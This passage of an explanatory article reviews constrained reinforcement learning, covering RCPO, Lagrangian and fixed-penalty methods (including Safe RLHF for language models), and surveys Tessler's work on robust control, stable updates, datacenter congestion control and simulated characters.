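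The starting value of $\lambda$ also matters. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), in which Jiaming Ji and colleagues extended Safety Gym, warns that a high value makes early exploration safer but can keep the agent from completing its task, while a low one delays the search for safe behaviour. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the related library OmniSafe, gives similar advice about the learning rate.

How well the rule works also depends on the underlying learning algorithm. In *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues tested eight safe-learning methods on industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power plants and managing stock. TRPO with a multiplier was the strongest overall and met the cost limit in five settings, more than any other method. DDPG, which learns from stored past experience, met it in only one when used with a multiplier. The study also found that on-off decisions,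 where a small change in an action can suddenly break a constraint, made the multiplier noisy and training unstable.

### RCPO under a limit of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, tested an algorithm under the name RCPO and nine other established methods. They set the cost limit to zero because they were interested in cases where any violation is a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person. Their own method, SB-TRPO, has no multiplier. At each update, it calculates the largest cost reduction possible with a small policy change, requires 75% of that reduction, and increases reward within that requirement.

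Each method trained for 20 million steps, with five runs per task. In the navigation tasks, a simulated point robot or car must circle, push an object or travel to goals among hazards. In the velocity tasks, a hopper or swimmer must stay below a speed limit.

| Task | RCPO: reward | RCPO: cost | SB-TRPO: reward | SB-TRPO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 11 | 13 | 7.5 | 0.28 |
| Point Push | −0.57 | 6.3 | 0.43 | 8.0 |
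| Car Push | −0.6 | 19 | 0.53 | 14 |
| Point Goal | about 0 | 12 | 2.4 | 18 |
| Car Goal | 0.29 | 16 | 2.1 | 18 |
| Hopper Velocity | 470 | 0.97 | 860 | 0.0003 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 19 | 5.1 | 49 | 0.87 |

SB-TRPO earned more reward than RCPO on six of the seven tasks and had a lower cost on four. RCPO was somewhat safer on three navigation tasks, but it achieved almost nothing on them. On the harder navigation tasks, neither method came close to zero cost.

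Wagner and colleagues attribute the trouble with Lagrangian methods to the zero limit. Costs are never negative, so the measured cost can never fall below the limit, and the multiplier can only rise. The agent behaves unsafely for a long time if the multiplier starts too low, and a multiplier that gets too high cannot come back down. The theory also offers less support here, because Paternain and colleagues' proof that there is no duality gap needs a policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin, and no policy can have a cost below zero.

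A zero limit is stricter than any Tessler and colleagues tried, since even their most constrained rover was allowed to crash on one trip in a hundred. The results are therefore good evidence against using RCPO where no violation is acceptable, but weak evidence of how it performs under an ordinary limit. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit to 15, the established methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, their reward rose modestly.

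There is also some doubt about which algorithm they tested. They took RCPO from SafePO, a library by the developers of Safety-Gymnasium, and the code that SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* describes for such algorithms differs from the published method. RCPO trains one critic on the penalised reward. SafePO estimates separately how much better than expected an action is for reward, $A_R$, and how much more costly it is, $A_C$. It then combines them:

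$$A = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1 + \lambda}$$

Separate estimates have a practical advantage, because a critic trained on the penalised reward has to relearn its predictions whenever $\lambda$ changes. SafePO also updates $\lambda$ with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient. Steady violations therefore raise $\lambda$ by about its learning rate at every update, whatever their size. At the rate of 0.035 in SafePO's example, the 1,000 updates in the zero-limit tests could take $\lambda$ to about 35, where reward has less than 3% of the weight in the formula above. That would explain why a robot avoids some hazards but makes no progress on its task.

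SafePO's RCPO is thus probably a variant, and its scores are better evidence about Lagrangian methods in general than about the guiding penalty.

### Lettuce and limits in every state

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) used RCPO with PPO to control a simulated greenhouse over a 40-day winter lettuce crop. Every half hour, the controller sets the heating, ventilation and carbon dioxide supply. The reward is profit, and the cost measures how far temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide stray from acceptable ranges. Compared with PPO with a fixed penalty, the full system reduced violations by 18.65% and increased profit by 2.91%.

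The researchers had also changed the type of neural network and told the controller the time of day. Their test of each part separates these effects:

| Controller | Profit (€ per m²) | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 3.782 ± 0.146 | 0.858 |
| RCPO alone | 3.543 ± 0.061 | 0.695 |
| RCPO with the new network and time of day | 3.892 ± 0.147 | 0.698 |

RCPO accounts for all of the reduction in violations, bringing them just under the chosen limit of 0.7. It also lowered profit by 6.32%, as tighter constraints usually do. The other two changes more than made up for this loss, but the final profit gain over the fixed penalty is smaller than the spread between runs. A fairer test of RCPO's effect on profit would give the fixed-penalty controller the same network and the time of day.

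The guiding penalty probably suits the greenhouse. The critic's discount factor is 0.98 per half hour, so a violation five days away counts for less than 1% of its full weight. But the weather disturbs the greenhouse every day, and a controller that keeps each day's violations low will also keep the season's total low.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, describe RCPO as one of the methods that limit the total cost of an episode. They want a limit that holds in every state. Using a single multiplier, or penalty weight, for all states tends to make the agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones, so they train a second neural network that gives each state its own multiplier.

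Using a network to set the penalty makes the usual oscillation worse, because raising the penalty in one state also raises it in similar states that may be safe. To steady training, the method adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and responds immediately, and it trains the network towards a calculated target value for each state. In the reported experiments it beat existing methods on both reward and safety, but it departs much further from ordinary actor-critic learning than RCPO, which adds only a single number.

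### Adaptive and fixed penalties in language models

Developers of language models face a similar trade-off between helpful and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then train the language model to score well on it. Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2024) adds a cost model that scores harmfulness. Training then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a threshold, with $\lambda$ adjusted along the way.

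Safe RLHF uses the same Lagrangian form as RCPO, but Borkar had already used it in 2005, so the similarity doesn't show that Safe RLHF derives from RCPO. Safe RLHF also has less need for a guiding penalty, since its cost model scores a whole answer at once.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for going back to a fixed weight. They object that adjusting $\lambda$ makes training unstable and guarantees the limit only on average over many versions of the model, which nobody can combine into one. Their penalty applies only to the part of the cost above the threshold:

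$$\max_{\pi}\ \left[J_R^{\pi} - \lambda \max(0,\ J_C^{\pi} - \alpha)\right]$$

The new penalty applies only to torque above the limit, while the fixed penalties in the RCPO experiments applied to all of the robots' torque. In the earlier example of a motor with one setting, an ordinary fixed penalty gives the right torque of 0.25 only if the weight is exactly 1.5. With the new penalty, any weight of 1.5 or more gives exactly 0.25, so the designer only has to find a weight that is large enough.

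Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under their penalty exceeds the limit by at most an amount proportional to $1/\lambda$. A policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so a policy that breaks the limit can be the best only if its extra reward is at least as large as its penalty, and the extra reward is bounded. However, the minimum penalty weight scales with the reward, so doubling the motor's reward doubles the minimum weight. The proof also assumes that training finds the best policy, and the bound applies only to the average harm score, so individual answers can still be harmful.

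In their tests, human evaluators preferred the new system's answers in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This result doesn't show whether a fixed penalty works better than an adaptive one, because the system also had a new cost model, trained on answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The old cost model was trained on comparisons between answers and sometimes rated a safe answer as harmful because it contained a word such as "dangerous".

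## Tessler's other research, from robust control to simulated characters

### Preparing for disturbed actions

RCPO deals with an agent that does things its designer doesn't want. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019), which appeared the same year, is about an agent whose actions don't come out as intended, perhaps because someone pushes the robot or because the robot is heavier than the one used in training.

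Tessler and his coauthors train the agent to earn as much total reward as it can while an imagined adversary tries to make that reward as low as possible. A number $p$ between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's power. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action $\bar{a}$ replaces the agent's action $a$ with probability $p$, which resembles an occasional hard shove. In the noisy version, the agent always performs the blend $(1-p)\,a + p\,\bar{a}$, which resembles a constant force such as extra weight. Older robust methods needed a list or range of possible conditions, such as all the masses a vehicle might have. This method needs only $p$ from the designer, but it can't prepare the agent for every kind of disturbance.

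The probabilistic version is easier to solve. Only one of the two players acts at any step, so the value of a state splits into two parts:

$$V(s) = (1-p)\,\max_{a} Q(s,a) + p\,\min_{a} Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The agent picks the action with the highest $Q$, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. The adversary still affects this choice by lowering the value of dangerous states. For a robot, being next to a drop has a low value because the adversary would step over the edge, so the robot learns to keep its distance.

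In the noisy version, the best policy may have to be random. Suppose $p = 0.5$, both players choose a number between −1 and 1, and the reward is the distance of their average from zero. If the agent always picks the same number, the adversary can pick its negative and make the reward zero. But if the agent picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, it earns 0.5 on average whatever the adversary picks.

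Tessler, Efroni and Mannor proved that a simple procedure solves the probabilistic version. In each round, the agent finds its best reply to the current adversary, and the adversary's policy then moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the most damaging reply. Each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most $1 - \eta + \gamma\eta$, which is 0.99 when $\eta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The proof assumes a finite number of states and exact calculation.

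For simulated robots, they trained two neural networks, an actor and an adversary, with a variant of DDPG. They acknowledge that this practical method departs from the theory and write that it "should be seen as a heuristic". It searches only for deterministic policies, even in the noisy version. The theory also predicts that in the probabilistic version it shouldn't matter which player gets more training, but in one experiment performance fell when the adversary got more updates than the actor. The actor's smaller share of the training may explain this.

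They tuned the method on a single robot, the one-legged hopper. They tried five values of $p$, four ratios of actor to adversary updates and three ways of exploring, with five training runs for each combination. They then tested each final policy over 100 episodes, without an adversary but with body masses they had not used in training. The probabilistic version did best with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version often did well too, but its results followed no clear pattern.

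With so many combinations of settings, the best result on the hopper would look good partly by luck. The other robots are a fairer test, because the researchers carried the chosen settings over unchanged. On most of them, both versions beat ordinary DDPG when random actions interrupted the policy, when the mass changed, and when there was no disturbance. The adversary may help by forcing the agent to explore. On the hopper, the probabilistic version beat DDPG even without the random noise that DDPG normally needs for exploration. However, DDPG was a modest baseline by then, since an improved version, TD3, had come out in 2018.

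The probabilistic version did worse than DDPG on InvertedPendulum, where the agent must balance a pole. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings from the hopper didn't suit this task, or that the adversary was too strong. Balancing a pole leaves little room for error, so one bad action in ten may be enough to ruin an episode.

### Policies that can move to distant actions

RCPO's robot controllers, like many others, drew their actions from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve around one preferred action. Tessler, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2019) showed in *Distributional Policy Optimization* how such a policy can get stuck. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle, and steering left earns a reward of 0.3, steering right earns 0.7, and driving straight earns nothing. A narrow Gaussian policy that starts on the left can only shift a little at a time, and every small shift to the right lowers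 its reward, so it stays on the left and earns 0.4 less than it could. They also proved that for any Gaussian starting policy, there is a problem of this kind in which the standard method of small updates loses about half of the best possible value.

Their alternative moves probability directly to better actions, however far away those are. Its practical form, the Generative Actor Critic, uses a network that turns random numbers into actions, so the distribution of actions can have any shape, including two separate peaks. At each update, the algorithm samples some actions uniformly from the whole range and others from a slowly changing copy of the policy. It discards those the critics score below the policy's current average and usually gives more weight to the better remaining ones. It then trains the network to produce actions distributed like the weighted sample. In the car example, the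 uniform samples would soon include steering right.

The researchers trained the algorithm five times on each of six simulated robots and compared it with DDPG, TD3 and PPO. The table shows the results for its best version and for the best of the other three algorithms.

| Robot | Difference in reward |
|---|---|
| Humanoid | +595% |
| Swimmer | +81% |
| Hopper | +17% |
| Walker2d | +14% |
| HalfCheetah | −4% |
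| Ant | −8% |

The huge gain on the humanoid partly reflects weak alternatives, since the best competing algorithm scored only about 580 points. The results also don't show that escaping from poor peaks caused the gains. The humanoid has 17 joints, and the few dozen or few hundred actions sampled at each update cover almost none of the possible combinations, so the algorithm could easily miss a distant peak. The sampling also requires a lot of computation, and Tessler and colleagues name reducing it as a top priority before anyone uses the algorithm on real robots.

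### Accepting only better policies

A learning agent can also lose a good policy after finding it. A simulated pole-balancer trained with TD3 could reach the maximum score of 1,000 and then do very badly after a few more updates. Researchers often smooth the learning curves they publish, which hides these collapses.

Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019) proposed a remedy in *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*. TD3 keeps a second copy of its policy, called the target, which moves slightly toward the working policy at every step. They instead froze the target and compared the working policy with it every 10,000 or 50,000 training steps, depending on the robot. For each comparison, they ran both policies for ten episodes. The working policy became the new target only if a t-test, a standard statistical comparison of two averages, gave 80–90% confidence that it was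 better.

In runs of a million steps, including the test episodes, TD3 did better at first, but the new rule overtook it and produced steadier scores. The statistics may matter less than the testing itself, since a cruder rule, which kept whichever policy had the best average so far, avoided the sharpest drops about as well overall, though it was less stable on the pole-balancing task.

The method isn't guaranteed to converge, and it can still make the policy worse. A working policy that is no better than the target passes the test 10–20% of the time, and a slightly worse one passes nearly as often. A run includes 20 to 100 tests, so a few such mistakes are likely.

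A later version of this work, *Never Worse, Mostly Better* by Khanna, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2023), adds an outside benchmark, such as a human operator or an older agent. In each state, the learner may use only actions very likely to improve on the benchmark, and otherwise the benchmark acts. The researchers used partly trained agents as benchmarks. The learner gradually took control, and its final performance matched or exceeded that of an ordinary learner on every task, including by 70% on the Atari driving game Enduro and 40% on the simulated ant. The learner could still sometimes do worse than the benchmark, because the rule works with probabilities. NVIDIA files the paper under "Safety" on its research site, but the paper describes the work in terms of stability and reliability.

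### Congestion in datacenters

Tessler began working on computer networks during an internship at NVIDIA, and this research went beyond simulation. In a datacenter, thousands of data streams, or flows, may pass through the same switch. If data arrives faster than the switch can forward it, packets wait in a queue, and once the queue is full, the switch drops any new ones. Engineers usually try to prevent this with hand-written rules, which tend to work for some traffic patterns and fail on others.

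Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues (2021) trained a policy for the task in *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control*. Each flow has its own copy of the policy. The copy knows only the flow's sending rate and how long a packet takes to travel to its destination and back, the round-trip time. It can't tell how many other flows there are. At each decision it multiplies its rate by a number between 0.8 and 1.2, and its reward is

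$$r = -\left(\text{target} - \frac{\text{round-trip time}}{\text{round-trip time in an empty network}} \cdot \sqrt{\text{rate}}\right)^2$$

This reward leads the flows to share the network fairly without communicating. Flows that meet at a crowded switch experience about the same delay, so they can all hit the target only if their rates are equal. For example, if one flow sends at 64% of the maximum rate and another at 16%, the square roots of their rates are 0.8 and 0.4. If a square root of 0.6 would hit the target at the current delay, the first flow has to slow down and the second has to speed up.

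Standard algorithms, including PPO, failed on this problem. Each copy sees only part of the network, which makes a critic's predictions unreliable, and random actions keep the flows from settling. The researchers therefore dropped the critic, which RCPO depends on. Because they had written the reward formula themselves, they could calculate from it whether a flow should speed up or slow down, and they used that to train a deterministic policy.

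They trained it with only two, four or eight flows and then tested it in simulation with up to 8,192. The table compares it with DCQCN, a widely used hand-written method. Fairness is the slowest flow's rate as a percentage of the fastest flow's.

| Flows | Learned policy: capacity used | Fairness | Queue delay | DCQCN: capacity used | Fairness | Queue delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 92% | 95 | 8 µs | 100% | 56 | 11 µs |
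| 1,024 | 90% | 70 | 15 µs | 100% | 50 | 13 µs |
| 4,096 | 91% | 44 | 26 µs | 95% | 65 | 12 µs |
| 8,192 | 92% | 29 | 42 µs | 95% | 64 | 12 µs |

The learned policy handled a thousand times more flows than it had trained on, while two other hand-written methods, HPCC and Swift, lost packets for long periods at 8,192 flows. But DCQCN did better than the learned policy on all three measures at the two largest sizes. The argument for the learned policy is that it performed acceptably in every test. For example, when short bursts interrupted a long flow, it let the long flow recover within a reasonable time, which DCQCN didn't.

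In the first test on real network cards, the policy took about 400 microseconds to react, although the researchers had designed it for hardware that would react in about one microsecond. With 2,000 flows, it used 72% of the switch's capacity, compared with 78% for DCQCN.

Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022), again with Tessler, removed this obstacle in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (network interface cards). The card's processor can't do the decimal arithmetic that neural networks normally use, and it has to make each decision in less than about two microseconds. A compressed version of the original network took 450 microseconds, and a simpler network took 17. The researchers recorded the simpler network's decisions and trained up to ten small decision trees to imitate them. The trees run on the card as a series of if-else statements,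 which take 0.9 microseconds.

In simulation, where both had the same reaction time, the trees performed as well as the network they copied. On real cards, the trees did much better because they reacted faster. With 64 flows, they delivered 86% of the possible useful traffic and lost fewer than two packets per flow, while the simpler network delivered 31% and lost about 60,000 packets per flow.

The team then tested the trees on a live cluster of 64 machines. When 4,096 flows converged on one receiver, the learned policy lost an average of 2.8 packets per flow, compared with 9.1 for Swift and 25.7 for DCQCN. DCQCN delivered slightly more data in such tests, but with much longer delays. When every machine sent data to every other, the learned policy delivered more than DCQCN, with shorter delays. It was slower than its rivals only for 32-byte messages, where it cut its rate unnecessarily.

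This is the best evidence that any of Tessler's methods works outside a simulator, though it comes from NVIDIA staff testing NVIDIA equipment. They also had to write their own version of Swift, because no official one existed. It is less clear whether datacenters adopted the method. In 2021, Tessler and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA was turning it into a product for some of the world's largest datacenters. But a year later, Fuhrer and colleagues wrote that no learned method was yet in production.

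### Simulated characters

Tessler's later work returns to simulation, this time to animate characters for games and virtual worlds. A physically simulated character has to move by driving its joints, as a robot does, and its movement also has to look human. A reward for looking human is hard to write, so researchers train such characters to imitate recordings of people.

Tessler, Kasten and colleagues (2023) built a controller of this kind in *CALM*. They trained a humanoid with a sword and shield on 160 recorded clips totaling just over 30 minutes. An encoder network compresses two seconds of recorded motion into a code of 64 numbers, which a policy network uses to move the character. A third network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the character's movements from the recorded ones, and the policy earns reward when the discriminator classifies the character's movements as recorded.

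The discriminator also receives the code, so the policy's movements must match the code as well as look realistic. If the code represents a kick, a realistic walk receives little reward. This reduces a common failure in which a controller produces the same few movements regardless of the request.

The researchers then trained a second policy to steer the first, for example to make the character crouch-walk in a chosen direction. A user can combine the parts with simple rules to have the character, for instance, crouch-walk to a target, kick it and then celebrate. The structure resembles that of Tessler's early Minecraft system.

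Human raters judged 78% of the character's movements similar to the requested ones, compared with 35% for ASE, an earlier controller. On two tasks that the system had not trained for, reaching a place and striking an object, it scored between 0.96 and 1 out of 1. Both tasks took place on flat ground, and the researchers expected trouble on stairs or rough terrain. The character also sometimes drifted when it should have stood still.

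CALM also uses hand-chosen weights. Its steering policy's reward adds a term for moving in the right direction to a term for keeping the requested style, and Tessler and colleagues report that balancing the two took "delicate tuning".

MaskedMimic, which Tessler published with four colleagues in 2024, treats control as filling in the gaps in a description of a movement. The controller receives a partial description, such as where a few parts of the body should be at certain moments, and produces a full-body motion that fits. One controller can therefore perform many tasks that would otherwise need separate training. In 2025, Tessler and another group of colleagues followed it with MaskedManipulator, for characters that handle objects as they move around. The CALM paper had listed interaction with objects as future work.

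*MaskAdapt* (2026) and *NaP-Control* (2026), two papers on controlling simulated characters, cite MaskedMimic. A robotics paper, *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (2026), cites MaskedManipulator.
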